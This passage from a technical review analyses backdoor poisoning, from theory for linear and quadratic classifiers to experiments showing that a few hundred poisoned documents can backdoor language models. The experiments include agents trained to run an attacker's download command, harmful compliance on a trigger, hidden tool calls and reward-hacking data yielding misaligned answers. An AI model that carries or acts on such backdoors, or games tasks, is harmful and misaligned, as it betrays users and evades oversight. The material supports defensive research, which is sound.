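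The margin assumption is harder to satisfy in practice because it rules out overlapping classes and wrong labels in the clean data, and real datasets have both. Some directions are exactly unused, such as pixels that are black in every image or table columns that never change. A developer can find and delete these before training. Directions with very little variation are harder to remove, because some may carry information the classifier needs.

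## The same backdoor in a network that learns its features

Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network can develop a new feature for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik studied a very simple version of this by adding one squared term to a linear classifier. With that term, the attacker can use a much weaker trigger when poisoned examples are rare.

### A linear classifier with one squared term

The classifier's output is

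f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The weights w and the constant c form an ordinary linear classifier. The vector u is the direction of the feature, and β sets how much the squared component of x along u adds to the output.

The clean data consists of two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ. As before, the attacker adds αv to some examples from class −1 and relabels them +1. The trigger now has the same strength in training and at test time. Seddik and Seddik write π for the poisoned share of class −1, so ε = π/2. They assume squared loss and unlimited data.

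The formulas are simplest when distances are in standard deviations of the noise. If Σ is the noise covariance matrix, then

S² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ and T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class mean. A trigger of strength α moves an input by A = αT. In these units the trigger is perpendicular to the class signal, and u·x has a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

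On clean data, training sets β to zero for every direction u. The projection u·x is centred at some value g in one class and at −g in the other, so (u·x)² has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information about the label.

Poisoning breaks this symmetry. Suppose u is the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. For clean inputs, (u·x)² averages 1. For poisoned ones it averages A² + 1, and they all have the label +1. A large square now predicts +1, so β becomes positive and the squared term acts as a trigger detector. (In the paper the attacker's class is −1, so β is negative there.)

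### Two powers of α or four

Without poison, the classifier's average output on class −1 is −S²/(1 + S²). A rare poisoned example has a target of +1 and therefore falls short by

D = 1 + S²/(1 + S²) = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²)

Suppose we give the model an extra input q that has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the other inputs. Least squares gives q a weight equal to the average of q times the remaining error, divided by the variance of q. For small ε, only the poisoned examples contribute to that average.

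In the linear model, q is the component along the trigger. It has variance 1 and averages A on poisoned examples, so its weight is εAD. At test time the trigger moves the input by A again, which raises the output by

εA²D

For the squared feature, take q = ((u·x)² − 1)/2. It has variance 1/2 and averages A²/2 on poisoned examples, so β = εA²D. At test time the trigger raises the output by about βA²/2, or

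εA⁴D/2

The trigger's strength matters once in training and once at test time. Squaring doubles its power both times, which turns α² into α⁴.

As the model fits the poisoned examples better, their shortfall shrinks. If r is the rise in output, the shortfall is D − r instead of D, which gives

linear: r = εA²(D − r), so r = D·εA²/(1 + εA²)

squared: r = εA⁴(D − r)/2, so r = D·εA⁴/(2 + εA⁴)

In Seddik and Seddik's limiting formulas for rare poison (small π) and a strong trigger (large α), the attack's success rate for given classes and a given trigger direction depends only on πα² in the linear model and only on πα⁴ with the squared feature. To keep the success rate constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) or π^(−1/4), respectively.

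For a 50% success rate, the trigger has to raise the average output from −S²/(1 + S²) to zero. With S = 1.5 and T = 1, the required strengths are:

| Poisoned share of class −1 (π) | Corrupted fraction (ε) | α, linear | α, squared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 37.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 118 | 12.9 |

When poisoned examples become a hundred times rarer, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong for the squared feature. If α stays fixed, the fraction of examples that must be poisoned doesn't depend on dataset size for either model, which matters for the language models in the next section.

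### Clean accuracy and the ceiling

Clean accuracy is Φ(S), or 93.3% for S = 1.5, and poisoning changes it only by terms of order π². The extra +1 labels shift the boundary slightly towards class −1, so class −1 loses accuracy and class +1 gains it. The two classes are equally common and equally dense at the midpoint, so the gain and the loss cancel to first order.

The attack changes the accuracy of each class at first order, so Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that it leaves no first-order sign for a defender to detect is true only of overall accuracy. With a weak trigger and π = 1%, the change is about 0.3 percentage points in each direction, which a defender could detect only with a very large test set.

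Both models also share a ceiling. With a very strong trigger, the average output on poisoned examples reaches its target of +1, and squared loss penalises going further. Noise along the class signal still spreads the outputs, with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²), so the success rate levels off at

Φ((1 + S²)/S)

apart from a small correction for π. This is 98.5% for S = 1.5. The squared feature lets the attacker approach the ceiling with a weaker trigger but doesn't raise it.

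Success keeps rising with α because the test trigger also gets stronger, whereas Flynn and colleagues used a fixed one. The formula for r implies that β itself peaks near A = (2/ε)^(1/4), or about 4.5 at ε = 0.5%, so a fixed test trigger should eventually lose its effect in this model too.

The required α is proportional to 1/T in both models, so low-variance triggers are still the most efficient when the classifier has a squared feature. If the noise along v is independent of the rest, halving the standard deviation along v doubles T. At a fixed α, the attacker then needs a quarter as many poisoned examples against the linear model and a sixteenth as many against the squared feature.

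### Whether training finds the feature

The calculation sets u in advance to the direction that responds most to the trigger. A random direction would be almost useless in high dimensions. With d input dimensions, its overlap with the trigger (the cosine between the two) is about 1/√d, and the squared term's effect is proportional to the fourth power of the overlap. The squared term matters more than the linear one only when the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. With 3,072 dimensions, a random direction's overlap is about 2%.

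Seddik and Seddik also trained u together with the other weights, for S = 1.5 and π = 10%. The learned direction's overlap with the trigger was 0.95 at A = 4 and 0.64 at A = 16. Its attack success rate was within 3 percentage points of the highest any direction could give.

This is encouraging for the theory, but 10% of a class is a lot to poison. On clean data no direction is better than any other, so only the poisoned examples pull u towards the trigger, and that pull is weak when they are rare. The theory also doesn't account for limited data, and in a balanced set of 10,000 examples, 0.01% of one class is half an example.

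The linear model may also understate what lazy training can do. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studied networks of squared units learning quadratic functions from unlimited data. Suppose the function is the square of the input's component along a single direction, like the trigger detector, and the network has half as many hidden units as input dimensions. The paper's formulas imply that training only the output weights captures almost none of the function's variance, while lazy training of the hidden weights captures about 75%. With at least as many units as dimensions, lazy training captures all of it.

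A wide lazy network could therefore build the same squared detector, and the α⁴ rule might also apply to it. The lazy network would probably need far more data, since a general quadratic function of 3,072 inputs has about 4.7 million coefficients. A network that learns its features can instead align the weights of a few units with the trigger. The proofs of the two exponents are for a linear and a quadratic classifier, and do not strictly extend to lazy training and feature learning.

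Lazy networks are vulnerable to backdoors. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) compared the neural tangent kernel, a similarity measure that describes very wide lazy networks, with the Laplace kernel, which gives nearby training examples the most influence. In a small test, the backdoor flipped only one test prediction under the Laplace kernel. The conjectured explanation is that the neural tangent kernel gives distant examples more influence. This would fit the earlier proof that one very long example can plant a backdoor in a ReLU network.

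### Tests on synthetic data and images

Seddik and Seddik compared the two models on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST (3 and 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships and birds). For each pair of image classes, they estimated the means and the covariance, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian classes with those values. They searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success for values of π from 1% to 36%.

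The required strength followed power laws with exponents close to −1/4 with the squared feature and −1/2 without it. Since the data were Gaussian and the models were the ones in the theory, this mostly confirms the algebra. The trigger lay along the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest direction for the attacker according to the formula for T.

They also reported success rates at particular strengths. These are the results for π = 1%, with the linear model first and the squared feature second:

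| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success at α = 1 | Attack success at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 33% / 70% |
| MNIST | 85% / 97% | 15% / 97% | 59% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% / 97% | 7% / 95% | 25% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% / 71% | 33% / 53% | 42% / 99% |

The image results are hard to interpret. When two equally common Gaussian classes have the same covariance, no classifier can beat the best linear one, so adding a squared term should not raise clean accuracy on MNIST from 85% to 97%. The two models probably differed in some other way too. Even the synthetic results don't quite fit the formulas, because a clean accuracy of 93% implies S is about 1.5, and then no single value of T gives both 33% and 70% at α = 5.

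Seddik and Seddik found more direct evidence by training a neural network in both regimes. The backdoor needed a smaller trigger when the network learned its features than when it trained lazily.

### A race between the trigger and the class features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyses gradient descent in a two-layer network that starts from random weights and has to learn to detect the trigger. Each input consists of several patches. One contains the class signal, which is the label y times one of K equally common feature vectors u, just as one photograph of an aeroplane might show its wings and another its tail. A second patch contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. In k of the n training examples, the attacker replaces a weak-noise patch with a fixed trigger v and changes the label.

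The network's units cube small responses, so the gradient in a direction grows with the square of the response. Let g be a filter's response to the trigger. Early in training,

growth of g ∝ (k/n)·‖v‖²·g²

The response starts at about σ₀‖v‖, where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches a fixed size after a time inversely proportional to its starting value. For the trigger, that time is proportional to

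n/(k·‖v‖³·σ₀)

Each class feature has length 1 and appears in about n/K examples, so the corresponding time is K/σ₀. The network therefore learns the trigger first if

ε·‖v‖³ > 1/K

ignoring constants. With ten class features, a trigger of length 1 needs a corrupted fraction of about 10%, and one of length 2 needs about 1.25%. The attack is easier when the classes are more varied, because each genuine feature then appears in fewer examples.

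After the network has learned both the trigger and the class features, the changed labels keep its response to the trigger stronger. A poisoned example contains a feature of class −1 but has the label +1, so its loss stays high until the response to the trigger outweighs the response to that feature.

Li and Liu proved that if k‖v‖² grows faster than n/K, the network approaches perfect clean accuracy and a perfect attack success rate as the patches get larger. The proof also requires k to be a vanishing share of n, so it applies only if the trigger's length or the number of class features keeps growing. And it requires n to be much smaller than the square root of the patch size, so with 10,000 examples, each patch would need more than 100 million numbers.

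The exponent also depends on the model. The race implies that the trigger's length must grow as ε^(−1/3), and the theorem's condition implies ε^(−1/2). Neither is an exact threshold, but they give little reason to expect an exponent of −1/4 in networks generally.

### How quickly networks learn poisoned examples

Based on the two-layer model with flipped labels, we would expect a network to fit mislabelled examples early if they share a trigger. Li and Liu poisoned 5% of a CIFAR-10 training set of aeroplanes and birds with a patch trigger and trained ResNet-18 on it. As expected, the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first five epochs. Filtering out high-loss examples could therefore leave the poisoned ones in the training set.

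*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also found that the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in most cases. The difference was greater with more poison and stronger triggers. But in some cases with BadNets, the patch attack that Li and Liu used, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned examples, although the backdoor eventually worked well. A fast drop in loss is therefore not a reliable sign of poisoning.

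### Fraction and count in the experiments

Li and Liu varied both the size of the training set and the corrupted fraction, in steps of one percentage point from 1% to 10%. They used ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 pair, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the digits 0 and 5 from MNIST. The table gives the lowest fraction at which the patch attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered inputs, along with the corresponding poison count:

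| Training images | MNIST: ε | MNIST: k | CIFAR-10: ε | CIFAR-10: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Above 10% | Above 200 | 4% | 80 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 3% | 120 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 1% | 100 |

The required fraction fell as the training set grew, but the required count showed no clear trend. Li and Liu take the falling fraction as support for their condition on k. But when the trigger and class features are fixed, that condition concerns the fraction, so it doesn't predict a roughly constant count.

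Their formula for training time offers a better explanation. The number of steps needed to learn the trigger is proportional to n/k. They trained for a fixed number of epochs, and with a fixed batch size the number of steps in an epoch is proportional to n. The number of epochs needed is therefore proportional to 1/k, regardless of dataset size. On this account, the larger datasets needed a smaller poisoned fraction partly because the networks trained for more steps. The measured times only partly agree, since they fell as k rose but less steeply than 1/k.

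Li and Liu also varied the brightness of the trigger on 6,000 MNIST images. The corner of these images is normally black, so half brightness means half the trigger strength α. The attack success rate passed 50% between ε = 5% and 6% at half strength, and between 1% and 2% at full strength. Doubling α therefore cut the required fraction by a factor of between 2.5 and 6. The linear rule, with πα² constant, predicts a factor of 4, and the squared-feature rule predicts 16. This was one small experiment, and Li and Liu did not design it to measure the exponent, but the result is much closer to the linear rule's prediction even though LeNet-5 can learn its own features.

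## Language models pretrained with a few hundred poisoned documents

In Li and Liu's image experiments, the number of poisoned images needed for a backdoor showed no clear trend as the training set grew, but the largest set had only 10,000 images. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied the same question in language models trained on up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tried.

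### Gibberish after a trigger

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double their original amounts of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

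A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any further training. Their measure was perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

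where T is the number of tokens in the generated text and pₜ is the probability of the t-th token. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has published the training curves. With 250 poisoned documents, they look like this:

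| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 500 documents, all four models ended between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents, none of them learned the backdoor.

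The minimum number of poisoned documents for the larger models may not be far above 100. In the runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to climb after they had trained on about 100 to 125 of them. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just before learning would probably have begun. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250.

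The extra runs on the smaller models varied the amount of clean data without changing the size of the model. The 600-million-parameter model started to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens in total. If success had depended on the fraction of the data that was poisoned, quadrupling the data would have quadrupled the number of poisoned documents needed.

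The comment-section attack described earlier could also get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. At the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 web pages.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour by teaching a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from every stage of training, and resumed its training from the halfway point. They varied how many examples in a poisoned batch carried the trigger (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The overall corrupted fraction ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack required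 more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches.

They also poisoned three Pythia checkpoints, taken about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. With the same learning rate, four fully poisoned batches gave a high attack success rate at all three. The last checkpoint had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first, but this made no visible difference.

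Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the poison count required. They summarised the runs with the formula

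attack success rate ≈ 0.86·n^(−0.86^k)

According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about three. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German on more than 80% of triggered inputs, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This number depended strongly on the learning rate. With a training set of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold lowered it from 90 to 20.

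Other groups have also found thresholds in fine-tuning. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, paired triggered harmful requests with the single word "Sure". Beyond about 50 such examples, the models almost always replied with that word. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls, in 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama runs, but it shows that the required number of poisoned examples can differ greatly between behaviours and training setups.

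Graf and colleagues' pretraining experiments offer a further check, although they were not designed for it. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted texts that praised one company over a rival. The test was how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They fixed the poisoned fraction, but multiplying it by the size of each training set gives the amount of poison:

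| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poisoned text had similar effects, although the poisoned fraction of the training data differed tenfold within each pair. The models in each pair also differed in size, so the larger one may have learned more from each text, which would have offset the lower poisoned fraction.

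### A command that has to survive post-training

Gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker, because almost any breakdown of the output counts as success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that 250 documents could also teach a large commercial model to leak private data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour. They aimed to produce a command-line agent that, when it meets a trigger, runs a fixed command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

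The poisoned documents appeared only in the pretraining data. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and each was then turned into an agent in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to follow instructions and write commands, preference training taught it to favour safer answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving tasks whose results a program could check.

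The experiments compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as change notes or manuals, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name.

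Declarations worked much better. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, they produced the following attack success rates after the last stage, averaged over three seeds. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses from the agent to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared in at least one. They also reported the average success rate per response.

| Parameters | File path: at least once in 32 | File path: per response | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: per response |
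|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With demonstrations, even the largest model reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string on the first measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response but leave a stated fact intact. The conversation format may also matter, because none of the demonstrations used the finished agent's format.

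It is unclear how much of the 92.7% success rate for file paths depends on the company's name in the path. The test prompts for that trigger were requests to set up software, and at least some asked for a remote setup script, so running a downloaded program was a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests and checked that the agent behaved normally on the remaining tasks without the trigger. They report no such check for setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The poison did have an effect, since models trained without it never produced the attacker's command on any prompt.

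Success fell sharply with less poison. Using the 4-billion-parameter model, declarations and the rare string, Hu and colleagues found:

| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents | At least once in 32 | Per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

These are single runs, and the first row is from the best of the three seeds, which averaged 10.5%. The last two rows represent about 13 and 22 successes in 32,000 responses, so the apparent improvement with fewer documents means little.

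The command appeared in 3.96% of responses, but 20% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries. If every response had an independent 3.96% chance of containing the command, about 73% of prompts would have produced it. Instead, the successes clustered on certain prompts, where the command appeared in about one response in five. The share of prompts with at least one success matters to an attacker who gets many attempts on varied tasks, but the share of responses is closer to how most other experiments measure attack success.

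With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so 250 of them made a smaller dose. Measured in tokens, the closest match to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents is the run with 2,500, which had a barely detectable effect.

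The results are compatible with a constant count, since a harder behaviour may have a much higher threshold, but they do not confirm one. When Hu and colleagues gave each model a training set in proportion to the model's size, 50,000 documents with the rare string led to success on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model had averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger training set. Neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned documents explains this pattern, which may be mostly chance because each setting had only one seed.

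### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their 72 models, so nobody knows whether the 250-document backdoor would have survived post-training. They cite earlier work in which backdoors that make a model output gibberish did survive, but the larger models in that work were trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter.

The smaller experiments show that whether a backdoor survives depends on what the later training contains. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened Pythia's backdoor over more than a thousand steps. The rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every mixing method had first reached nearly 100% success. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model had sometimes switched to German after strings that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

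In Llama, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 harmless examples. In GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell below 30% after training on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the same kind of training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. These examples countered the habit of answering in German, whereas the harmless examples for Llama were unrelated to harmful requests. This suggests that relevance matters more than quantity, although the comparison is between different models and behaviours.

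Twenty poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning left a backdoor that later clean data did not fully remove, but twenty at the end had no effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean examples had made the backdoor harder to learn. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well, unless the learning rate was close to zero by then.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor was much more durable. For the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and file paths, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before supervised fine-tuning, it averaged only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. None of the later stages contained examples that contradicted the planted rule.

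Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the preferences they had planted, and more so in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the planted behaviour. The two experiments used different behaviours, measures and fine-tuning data, and Graf and colleagues also gave larger models more text. There is not yet a good basis for predicting how persistence changes with model size in general.

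### Why the count might stay constant

The simplest explanation comes from how gradient descent adds up. Suppose a model reads each document once, in batches of size B, with learning rate η. A poisoned document with gradient g then changes the weights by −(η/B)·g in the one step where it appears. If k such documents have similar gradients, their combined contribution is about

−(η/B)·k·g

Adding clean documents adds training steps but doesn't shrink the steps taken on poisoned documents, so the total number of documents, n, does not appear in the expression for their effect. In the earlier linear models, the fraction of poisoned examples mattered because training continued until their effect balanced that of the clean examples. A language model that reads its data once may never reach that balance.

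This predicts that a higher learning rate should lower the required count, as it did for GPT-3.5, though by a factor of 4.5 rather than 16. The formula is approximate because gradients change as the model learns and most language models use optimisers that rescale them. It also assumes that a poisoned example has the same effect whether or not its batch contains others, which the Pythia results contradict. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Examples in the same batch all act on the same weights, so none can build on what the model learns from the others.

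The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning with small batches failed to plant a backdoor, even though it took 2 to 16 times as many steps as the runs with larger batches.

Training on clean data between poisoned documents could still undo the effect of the poison. It probably won't if the trigger is rare, because no clean document shows what should follow it. Similarly, one poisoned point was enough in the unused direction of the two-dimensional example because no clean point opposed it. The Llama experiments fit this account. When Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset, they added only harmless instructions. The examples that opposed the backdoor, which were harmful requests with refusals, always equalled the poisoned ones in number. Nobody has shown that a fixed number of poisoned examples would still work as the number of refusals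 grew.

But training on harmless examples can erase a backdoor even if none of them contradict it, as eventually happened with Llama. In a shuffled dataset of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the batches of 32 that Souly and colleagues used for Llama would include a new poisoned example about every 31 steps. That is probably often enough to refresh what the model has learned. If the gaps became long compared with the time the model takes to forget, the number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor should start to rise.

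The greater sample efficiency of larger models probably helps too. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, and the largest learned the backdoor best. In Souly and colleagues' runs, this advantage may have offset some of the dilution of the poison by clean data. It cannot explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same when they changed the amount of data for a single model size, or why the attack on the same Llama model still worked with 100 times more clean data.

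Seddik and Seddik present their theory of feature learning as a mechanism for the constant count, but it is only a partial one, because feature learning reduces the effect of dilution without removing it. In their model, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned share of one class. If the dataset becomes 20 times larger and the count stays fixed, π falls by a factor of 20, and the trigger must be 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger. For a linear classifier, the factor is 20^(1/2), or about 4.5.

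Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. With a fixed trigger, both of Seddik and Seddik's formulas require a constant fraction of the training data to be poisoned, so 250 documents for the smallest model would become about 5,000 for the largest. Larger models might respond more strongly to the same phrase, which would amount to a stronger trigger, but this would not explain why the measured count for the 600-million-parameter model hardly changed between 6 and 24 billion tokens, where the formulas predict a fourfold increase.

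## Fine-tuning mixtures in which clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments with gibberish and language switching, extra clean data made little difference to the backdoor or slowly weakened it. But in several fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that poisoned examples that did little on their own produced a backdoor once the training set also contained clean examples of the same kind. The name comes from the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

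### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

The first experiment relies on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. A language model can pass on a trait to another model that trains on its text, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait, as long as both models started from the same weights.

To make the poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. They kept only outputs that were plain lists of integers, so these examples contain no German. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ten everyday questions.

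After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists reduced the corrupted fraction ε from 100% to 4.8%, but the model then answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same fraction.

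The extra training steps that come with more clean data don't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

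The clean data also had to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate down to 0%. In a set of runs that reached 33.6% with clean lists only, replacing half of the lists lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

### Birds, gamed tasks and handwritten digits

The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. In another experiment's poisoned examples, Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer was a name from an 1838 book that is no longer used. In the clean examples, James or Alice made the same request and the answer was a name from the book that is still current. After training on poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. After training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, it did so 71.9% of the time.

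These rates are probably too high, because another language model scored the answers. Clarke and colleagues hand-checked 220 answers it had scored as positive, all from a second model, and found a consistent 19th-century character in only 55.5%. But the archaic fragments in the other answers also appeared only for Michael, so the behavior does depend on the trigger.

The third experiment used reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing it well. In the poisoned examples, the model was instructed that the only goal was to pass the grading script, and the answers gamed small tasks such as writing a definition. This instruction, which served as the trigger, was an inoculation prompt. Developers sometimes use such prompts in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an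 ordinary assistant prompt.

When the training instruction was present, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, after fine-tuning on 970 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The rate was 15.7% after fine-tuning on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples. Every run had the same number of steps, so the mixture produced more misaligned answers with one fifth of the poison and no extra training. Under the ordinary prompt, the mixture's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Some less closely related clean data also had a small effect in this experiment. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions, but only 6.0% with mathematics problems.

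Adding correctly labelled images of the poisoned digits made an image classifier respond more often to the poison's trigger on other digits. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read MNIST digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% when the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, but was 6.2% when the 9,000 extra images were of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead. The number of training steps was again fixed, so the network saw each poisoned image about 8 times with the extra images and 38 times without them.

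Without clean images of 0 to 4, the network learned to classify those digits as 7 whether or not they had the patch. It classified 83.5% of the unpatched ones as 7. Clean images of those digits contradicted this rule, leaving the patch as the only explanation for the wrong labels.

### Dividing the trait between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues propose a small regression model of this process. Each poisoned example contains two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael). Let t be the amount of the trait that the model attributes to the task and g the amount it attributes to the trigger, where 1 is the full trait. The fit on a poisoned example is t + g and its target is 1. A clean example contains only the task, and its target is 0. With k poisoned and m clean examples, training minimises

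k(1 − t − g)² + q·m·t² + a·t² + c·g²

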